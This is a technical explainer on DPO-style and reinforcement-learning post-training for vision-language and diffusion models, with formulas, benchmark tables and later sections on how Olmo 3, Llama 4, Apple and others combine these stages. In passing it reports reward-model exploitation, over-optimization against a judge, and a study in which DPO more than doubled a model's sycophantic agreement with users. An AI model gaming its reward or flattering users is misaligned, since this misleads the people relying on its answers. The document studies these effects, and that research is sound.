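log π(y_c|m, x) − log π(y_r|m, x) = [log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)] + [ℓ(y_c) − ℓ(y_r)]

The first bracket is the policy's preference given the text alone, and the second is what the image adds. The DPO loss depends only on their sum, so training can lower the loss by changing either one. For example, if the chosen responses are usually more cautious, the policy can learn to prefer cautious wording whether or not the image justifies it.

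Suppose the text contributes 3 to the gap and the intact image contributes 0.1. If hiding the important part of the image reduces its contribution to zero, the gap only shrinks from 3.1 to 3. The policy still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy on the preference data doesn't reveal how little it relies on the image.

Feng and colleagues call this visual insensitivity. In 200 samples, they compared LLaVA's internal representations of intact images with those of images that had important content removed. The two sets of representations largely overlapped, both before and after DPO.

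### Adding pairs of images

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image differs. The prompt and the chosen response stay the same, and a degraded image m′ takes the place of the rejected response. With r̂(m, x, y) = β log(π(y|m, x)/π_ref(y|m, x)), the extra loss is

L_image = −log σ(r̂(m, x, y_c) − r̂(m′, x, y_c))

Both terms score the same text, so if training makes that text more likely whatever the image shows, both terms rise equally and the loss doesn't change. The policy can reduce the loss only by making the response depend more on the image.

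There is still a loophole. The policy can make the response less likely with both images, as long as the probability falls faster with the degraded one. This is likelihood displacement again, with images in place of responses. mDPO therefore adds an anchor, which pushes the implicit reward of the chosen response above a threshold δ, normally zero:

L_anchor = −log σ(r̂(m, x, y_c) − δ)

With β = 0.1, the anchor loss is 0.97 when the chosen response's log-ratio has fallen to −5, and 0.60 when it is +2. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss, L_image and L_anchor.

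Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-v1.5-7B with DPO and mDPO on the same data and with the same settings:

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, false responses (%) | AMBER, false responses (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
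| LLaVA 7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Bunny's coverage fell by 8.2 points with mDPO, so part of its improvement probably came from mentioning fewer objects. The LLaVA result is easier to interpret because coverage ended slightly higher than it started, while hallucination fell by about ten points on AMBER.

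With Bunny, about half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of the eight categories, questions that assume something false about the image. Bunny scored 1.50 on these questions with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. Guessing from the text is most harmful on such questions, so the result supports Wang and colleagues' explanation. But the category has only 12 questions, and mDPO did slightly worse than DPO on questions about objects' attributes and about surroundings.

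The two additions worked much better together. With Bunny, the image loss alone raised DPO's score from 2.28 to 2.50, the anchor alone raised it to 2.36, and using both raised it to 2.96. The loophole in the image loss may explain why that loss needs the anchor.

### Hiding the part that matters

The choice of degraded image affects how much the policy learns. An unrelated photo is too easy to reject, while a slightly altered copy may still support the response. Wang and colleagues got their best results from a random crop of less than 20% of the original, but such a crop may or may not include the object in question.

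To create a rejected image, PEA-DPO makes 30 copies of the original, each with a random 9% masked. CLIP, a model that maps images and text to comparable vectors, then measures how similar each copy is to the original. PEA-DPO uses the least similar copy as the rejected image. Since every mask covers the same area, this copy has probably lost the most important content.

The basic PEA-DPO loss adds α times L_image to the ordinary DPO loss. Feng and colleagues tested a modified version, mPEA-DPO, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. For each comparison, its loss is

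max(0, γ − gap)

where the gap is the chosen average minus the rejected one. Training on a comparison stops once the gap reaches γ. They set γ to 1.5 for pairs of responses and 4.5 for pairs of images, with α = 0.2. A gap of 4.5 means that the intact image makes a typical token about 90 times as likely as the masked image does. Hiding 9% of a picture is unlikely to have so large an effect, so the image loss probably keeps pushing throughout training.

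On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 3.02, and the share of Object HalBench responses with a false object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%. On the 13B version, the score rose from 2.42 to 3.16, and that share fell from 46.3% to 4.3%.

The ablation on the 7B model gives less credit to the images than the method's name suggests. The MMHal-Bench scores were:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
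| Before training | 2.11 |
| Image loss only | 2.44 |
| Response loss only | 2.81 |
| Both | 3.02 |

The response loss alone accounts for 0.70 of the 0.91-point gain. Feng and colleagues didn't run plain DPO on the same data, so it's also unclear how much of that 0.70 comes from their modification to the loss. RLAIF-V, an earlier method that uses the plain DPO loss, scored 3.00 in their comparison but did clearly worse on Object HalBench, with 16.0% false responses.

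Feng and colleagues also tried four other ways of degrading the image. Training with both the image loss and the response loss scored 2.69 with random crops, 2.64 with masked blocks and 2.47 with rotation, all worse than the 2.81 from the response loss alone. Only fully black images did better, at 2.90. A rotated photo still contains everything the response describes, so training the policy to assign the response a lower probability when the photo is rotated may teach it something false.

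Feng and colleagues, citing *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), note that the Object HalBench measure doesn't penalize short responses. They therefore checked what share of the real objects the descriptions still mentioned. With mPEA-DPO, the figure was 52.3%, close to the 54.5% of a strong rival method. They don't give the figure before training, but the 7B model's coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, so the model became somewhat less informative. Its general abilities changed little, with gains of 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks and losses of 1 to 2 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions.

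### Do image-aware losses beat plain DPO?

Image-aware losses have not always beaten plain DPO in experiments by other researchers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models on RLHF-V, a dataset of more than 5,000 pairs. They compared DPO with mDPO, with CHiP, another image-aware method, and with their own MISP-DPO. The average improvements over the starting model on five benchmarks, in percent, were:

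| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.1 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| mDPO | 0.2 | −1.2 | 10.5 |
| CHiP | 5.6 | −1.3 | 11.8 |
| Three random rejected images | 22.2 | −0.4 | 8.6 |
| MISP-DPO | 30.1 | 5.4 | 19.9 |

MISP-DPO compares the correct image with three rejected ones at once. It picks them from a large photo collection so that each is wrong in a different way, such as showing the wrong object or the wrong setting. Its loss on the images is

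log(1 + Σ_i exp(r̂(m_i, x, y_c) − r̂(m, x, y_c)))

With a single rejected image, this is the same as L_image. Choosing the images well added 6 to 11 points over using three random ones.

mDPO came out behind plain DPO on all three models, the opposite of Wang and colleagues' result. The rerun isn't a fair test of mDPO, because Li and colleagues used noisy images made by a diffusion process instead of the crops that had worked best for Wang and colleagues. Their own method also had a different β. The averages give a lot of weight to measures that start low. More than two fifths of DPO's 21.1% on LLaVA comes from one measure that rose from 12.3 to 22.6.

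The data may explain the rest. In RLHF-V, people corrected only the wrong segments of a response, so the chosen and rejected responses differ mainly in what they claim about the image, and plain DPO has fewer cues in the wording to learn from. Wang and colleagues paired whole responses from a pool of 12 models, whose styles could easily reveal which response was preferred. If this is right, a developer can fix much of the problem by editing the model's own responses instead of changing the loss.

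In OPA-DPO, one of the methods that Yu and colleagues review, GPT-4V corrects the model's responses, and the model is fine-tuned on the corrections before DPO begins. This keeps the preference pairs close to what the model would write, as in the text experiments where DPO did best.

### Easy pairs and reliable pairs

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found that plain DPO reduced LLaVA's hallucinations but also noticeably lowered its general ability. They attribute this to overfitting on easy pairs, in which the hallucination is obvious. They sorted held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty and tracked the implicit rewards during training. In all three runs with different random seeds, rewards rose fastest for the easiest group and stayed lowest for the hardest. This only suggests overfitting, since hard pairs contain similar responses and would have smaller margins under any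 method.

DA-DPO estimates each pair's difficulty with existing vision–language models and multiplies β by a factor between 1 (hardest) and 2 (easiest). With a base value of 0.2, β ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. The larger β initially gives an easy pair twice the gradient weight of a hard one. As the gap between the log-ratios grows, the easy pair's weight falls faster, and it drops below the hard pair's once the gap passes about 4.4. DA-DPO thus trains on easy pairs from the start but limits how far the policy moves on them.

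MM-DPO, the loss from the 2025 MM-RLHF project, does nearly the opposite. Yu and colleagues explain that it gives more weight to pairs with a large gap between their reward-model scores. A large gap suggests that the label is reliable but also that the pair is easy. It therefore makes sense to emphasize such pairs when many labels are wrong and to limit their weight when the labels are clean.

MM-RLHF relied on human rankings that took 58 annotators and experts two months to produce, according to *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025).

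### Reinforcement learning against DPO

None of these experiments trains one vision–language model with PPO, RLOO and DPO on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues write that DPO often matches or exceeds reinforcement learning on some benchmarks and is simpler and more stable, but they base this on a review of other work, not a controlled test.

Feng and colleagues' MMHal-Bench scores provide almost no evidence about how PPO compares with DPO. LLaVA-RLHF, trained with PPO, scores 1.88, while mDPO scores 2.39 and plain LLaVA-v1.5-7B scores 2.11. But the 7B LLaVA-RLHF started from an earlier version of LLaVA that read images at 256 × 256 pixels, and LLaVA-v1.5 reads them at 336 × 336.

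The evidence for RLOO comes from mathematical reasoning. Yu and colleagues report that LMM-R1 used RLOO to train a vision–language model on text-only mathematics problems, and that the model improved on mathematics benchmarks with images, so some of the reasoning skill evidently carried over. The training did not need a reward model that could read images, because a program can check the answers to these problems.

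Some visual tasks also have checkable answers. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method related to GRPO that trains models to locate objects. The reward depends on how many of the right objects the model finds and how many of its findings are correct, so a policy can't raise it just by writing a longer description. Open-ended description has no such check, so the weakness that Sun and colleagues found is most serious there.

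### Denoising steps as actions

Some image generators write an image as a sequence of tokens, so the methods for text apply with little change. Diffusion models work differently. They start from random noise z_T and remove a little of it in each of T steps until they reach the finished image z_0. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution:

π(z_{t−1}|z_t, x) = N(μ(z_t, t, x), σ_t²)

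The network computes the mean μ from the current image, the step number and the prompt, and σ_t sets how much randomness the step adds.

When reinforcement learning is applied to a diffusion model, the state is the prompt and the current noisy image, and the action is the next image. A reward model scores only the finished image, as it scores only the finished response in text. The probability of each step is easy to compute because it depends on the distance between the sampled image and the predicted mean. The policy gradient therefore has the same form as for text, except that it sums over denoising steps instead of tokens.

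The probability ratios are harder to control than in text. Suppose the model represents an image with 16,384 numbers and an update moves the mean of each one by 1% of σ_t. The log ratio for a single step then averages about −0.82, with a standard deviation of 1.28. A typical ratio is about 0.44, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Diffusion training therefore needs very small updates or a rescaled ratio.

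DDPO (2023) applied PPO to diffusion models, using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) replaces that average with the RLOO baseline in a method named leave-one-out PPO (LOOP). The policy generates K images for each prompt, and the baseline for each image is the average reward of the other K − 1 images.

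A running-average baseline lags behind an improving policy. Suppose the average is 5 and the policy generates four images that score 6.5, 6, 6 and 5.5. All four get positive advantages, of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the update reinforces even the worst image. With LOOP, the advantages are about 0.67, 0, 0 and −0.67.

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives LOOP's objective as

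(1/K) Σ_i Σ_t clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) (R_i − b_i)

where ρ_{i,t} is the ratio for step t of image i. Every denoising step of an image gets the same advantage, as every token does in RLOO. The formula lacks the minimum that PPO takes between the clipped and unclipped terms. As written, a step whose ratio leaves the range gets no gradient at all, even when the policy has moved in the wrong direction and PPO would correct it.

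Both works prove that LOOP's estimate has lower variance than PPO's. However, LOOP averages over K images per prompt, which reduces variance whatever the baseline. If PPO generates only one image per prompt, the proof doesn't show which method learns more from the same number of images. This matters because image generation is slow. With 50 denoising steps and K = 4, LOOP runs the network 200 times per prompt before it can make an update.

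### A bound in place of a likelihood

DPO is hard to apply to diffusion models for a different reason. Its loss depends on the probability of the finished image, π(z_0|x), but many sequences of noisy images can lead to the same image. Computing the exact probability is infeasible because it requires integrating over all of them.

Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, gets round this in three steps. It first defines the implicit reward of an image as the average, over the paths that lead to it, of β log(π(path|x)/π_ref(path|x)). This average is inside the DPO loss, where it is still hard to compute. But −log σ is a convex function, so for any random quantity u,

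−log σ(E[u]) ≤ E[−log σ(u)]

Diffusion-DPO minimizes the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the intended loss, and can estimate it from one randomly chosen step at a time. It also needs paths that end at the labelled images. Drawing these from the policy is impractical, so it approximates them by adding noise to the finished images, as in ordinary diffusion training. With this approximation, the result is no longer strictly a bound.

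The loss that comes out compares denoising errors. For each pair, the training program adds noise to both images and asks the policy and the reference model to predict that noise. If e is the policy's squared error and e_ref the reference model's, the loss is

−log σ(−w[(e_c − e_ref,c) − (e_r − e_ref,r)])

where w combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose w = 10, and that training has lowered the error on the chosen image by 0.05 and raised it on the rejected one by 0.02. The margin is then 0.7, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40.

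If the error had instead risen by 0.05 on the chosen image and by 0.12 on the rejected one, the loss would be the same. The policy would have become worse at producing both images, so likelihood displacement is possible here too.

Diffusion-DPO needs much less compute per update than LOOP. For one pair at one noise level, it runs two passes through the policy and two through the reference model, plus the gradient computation, and it doesn't generate any images from the policy. But like offline DPO on text, it can't correct new faults that appear during training.

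## How do developers combine these methods in current models?

Developers who publish their recipes often use direct preference methods and reinforcement learning in successive stages. In 2024 and 2025, the usual open recipe was DPO followed by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Meta reversed that order for Llama 4, while Apple used RLOO straight after supervised fine-tuning.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how these combinations developed. InstructGPT used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a reward model and PPO. Llama 3, in July 2024, used no online reinforcement learning. Each of its six training rounds consisted of SFT on responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, followed by DPO. Tülu 3, released that November, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in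 its paper. OLMo 2 kept the same three stages, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the last stage consistently improved the model's benchmark scores.

### Olmo 3 runs DPO before reinforcement learning

The best-documented example is Olmo 3 Think, a pair of reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training them with SFT on long reasoning traces, then DPO, then a modified GRPO.

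Olmo's DPO stage uses preference pairs that nobody judged. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected one. The Olmo team calls this delta learning, on the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of either one.

They tested the idea on a development version of the 7B model, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team suspects that imitating the chosen responses hurt the model because they were worse than its earlier training data.

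This result is surprising because in the 2024 experiments, DPO did worst on pairs written by other models. The large contrast between the paired responses may explain it, since likelihood displacement is worst when the two are similar. The test compared DPO only with imitation, so pairs written by Olmo itself might have worked even better.

The team then left out stages one at a time. These are some of the 7B model's scores, where LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFEval tests whether answers obey explicit instructions:

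| Training | Average of ten | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Leaving out DPO lowers the score by 2.2 points, and leaving out reinforcement learning lowers it by 1.4. Each result comes from a single run, and about a third of the 2.2 points comes from GPQA, the benchmark that varied most when the team repeated its evaluations. The stages also improve different skills. Reinforcement learning after DPO raised the IFEval score by more than six points but lowered the programming score.

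The ablation used 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and a longer final stage might change the balance. When the team extended the 32B model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the team saw no sign that performance had fully levelled off.

### Llama 4 runs DPO last

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta found that SFT and DPO could over-constrain the model, restricting exploration during reinforcement learning and hurting reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of Maverick's SFT data as too easy, and 95% of the SFT data for the two-trillion-parameter Behemoth. During reinforcement learning on text and images, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter out prompts that were too easy. The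 final DPO stage dealt with "corner cases related to model response quality".

Exploration matters because a policy that always produces the same wrong solution never finds a better one to reinforce. The Olmo experiments partly test Meta's concern. DPO lowered the 7B model's entropy, making its choices less varied, but it also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at an AIME problem was correct, for up to 32 attempts.

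Meta published no ablation of its training stages, so it's unclear how much their order contributed to Llama 4's results. Meta's and the Olmo team's accounts may also be compatible, since Meta objects to heavy preference training before reinforcement learning, and the Olmo team limited its DPO stage to one pass and found that stopping early was important.

The chat scores of the 32B Olmo model give some support for Meta's order. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 69.1 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after reinforcement learning and 69.1 after the extended run, so the long final stage erased the whole gain from DPO. A light DPO stage at the end might have restored it, though nobody reports trying this on Olmo. The loss isn't inevitable, because the 7B model's score rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1.

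Unwanted effects of DPO can persist through later reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which a 7B Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced a lower rate than training only on the delta-learning pairs, so the choice of pairs contributed to the increase.

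### Apple uses RLOO for text and images

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes RLOO as the main algorithm for preference training. Apple applied RLOO after SFT to both the on-device model and the larger server model, and had already used it for the previous generation.

The training uses both text and images and updates every parameter, including those of the vision encoder. A reward model trained on text-only and image–text comparisons scores responses to general prompts of both kinds. For mathematics problems, and for science and mathematics questions about images, the reward comes from a rule-based check of the answer. RLOO needs no change to handle this mixture of rewards because it only compares scores for responses to the same prompt.

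In Apple's human evaluations of multilingual performance, the model trained with RLOO beat the SFT model in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties (a 16:9 win-loss ratio). This shows the value of adding a reinforcement learning stage after SFT, but it is little evidence for RLOO in particular, because Apple doesn't compare it with PPO, GRPO or DPO there.

Apple also found that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of its preference data, usually when the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. It trained a second reward model to identify prompts with more consistent judgements, and used that model to select text prompts for reinforcement learning. On a text-only model, the new prompt set improved results over an earlier set by 4% on Arena-Hard, 7% on AlpacaEval and 5% on Math500. These gains are as large as many of the gaps between training methods in the 2024 experiments.

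### What verifiable rewards changed

DeepSeek took verifiable rewards furthest with R1-Zero, applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, quotes DeepSeek as saying it avoided a learned reward model because the policy might exploit it during large-scale training. DeepSeek also abandoned reward models that score intermediate steps. It found steps in general reasoning hard to define and to check for correctness, and it expected the policy to exploit these models too.

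Removing the reward model makes PPO less attractive, because the critic is usually initialized from it. A group of sampled responses can replace the critic with less computation. If three of eight answers are correct, their mean reward of 0.375 estimates the policy's chance of solving the problem, which a critic would have to predict before the first token. This makes RLOO and GRPO convenient, although PPO with a repaired critic has outperformed GRPO on long solutions.

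Developers' implementations often differ from the algorithms they are named after. Olmo's version of GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, raises the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, and averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. These changes make it mathematically closer to clipped RLOO than to the original GRPO.

Pass/fail rewards also make prompt selection part of the method. For the 7B model, the Olmo team sampled eight responses to each prompt before training and discarded prompts with more than five correct responses. During training, they dropped any group of responses whose rewards were all equal and kept sampling until the batch was full.

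The Olmo team, like many developers who use verifiable rewards, dropped the KL penalty. It says that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

That claim holds for their mixed training data more clearly than for verifiable rewards in general. When they trained only on instruction-following prompts, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. An answer can obey every instruction about format and length and still be a bad answer. Training on a mixture of tasks kept both scores high. The full mixture for the Think models was:

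| Task | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 1 if the response meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Programming | 23,110 | Based on tests passed |
| General chat | 21,387 | Judge model's score from 0 to 1 |

A fifth of the prompts therefore relied on a judge model, Qwen3 32B, although the stage is named after verifiable rewards. The team credits this judge with keeping the chat responses well formed, which is part of what a KL penalty would otherwise do. The judge can be biased, so over-optimization remains a risk.

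### Where developers still use preference data

Preference data remains most useful where no program can check the answer. Lambert associates it mainly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Apple's reward model covers general helpfulness, including open-ended questions about images, and Meta's last DPO stage covers response quality. The Olmo 3 team added multi-turn conversations to the DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without long reasoning, and used the preference pairs to encourage concise answers. Preference data is also used for safety, the subject of about 12,000 prompts in the Think model's DPO data.

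The division isn't strict, though. More than 40,000 of those DPO prompts are mathematics or programming problems that the Olmo team used specifically to improve reasoning, and a program could presumably have checked the answers to many of them.

### Specialists and distillation in 2026

Several open-weight models released in 2026 moved much of the reinforcement learning into separate specialist models. Lambert and Timbers outline these recipes:

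| Model | Released | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | January | SFT, about six specialists, distillation into one model |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January | SFT on text, joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general ability in turn |
| DeepSeek V4 | April | More than ten specialists, distillation into one model |
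| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June | SFT, two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June | Three specialist reinforcement learning runs, SFT on their outputs, a final run |

MiMo, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer trains a teacher for each domain, normally with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general student model writes its own responses, and training minimizes the student's divergence from the relevant teacher:

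KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = E[Σ_t (log π(a_t|s_t) − log π_teacher(a_t|s_t))]

This is the usual KL penalty with a teacher in place of the reference model. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the token adds log 6, or about 1.79, to the divergence. If the teacher gives it 0.9 instead, the token subtracts about 0.41. The student gets separate feedback on every token without a critic.

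Distillation is also closely related in theory to PPO and RLOO. Maximizing the KL-penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), so a teacher that matched the optimal policy π* would give the student the same target as reinforcement learning. Real teachers fall short of π*, and the student inherits their errors.

Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to conflicts between skills, since mixing mathematics, programming and agentic tasks in one run eventually improves some at the expense of others. Separate teams can also train specialists in parallel. In the smaller-scale Olmo experiments, however, a mixed run matched or beat the single-domain runs on the benchmarks, despite earning lower training rewards in each domain. The survey gives no ablations showing when mixing begins to hurt performance.

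None of these outlines lists DPO as a separate stage. However, according to the survey, MiMo's specialists went through older kinds of post-training, which may have included some preference training.

### What developers don't disclose

Meta doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm behind Llama 4. Lambert and Timbers' survey includes no current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it describes the closed recipes of 2024 only as having many stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert places OpenAI's o1 among the reasoning models trained with policy-gradient methods on verifiable rewards, which could mean PPO, RLOO or GRPO.
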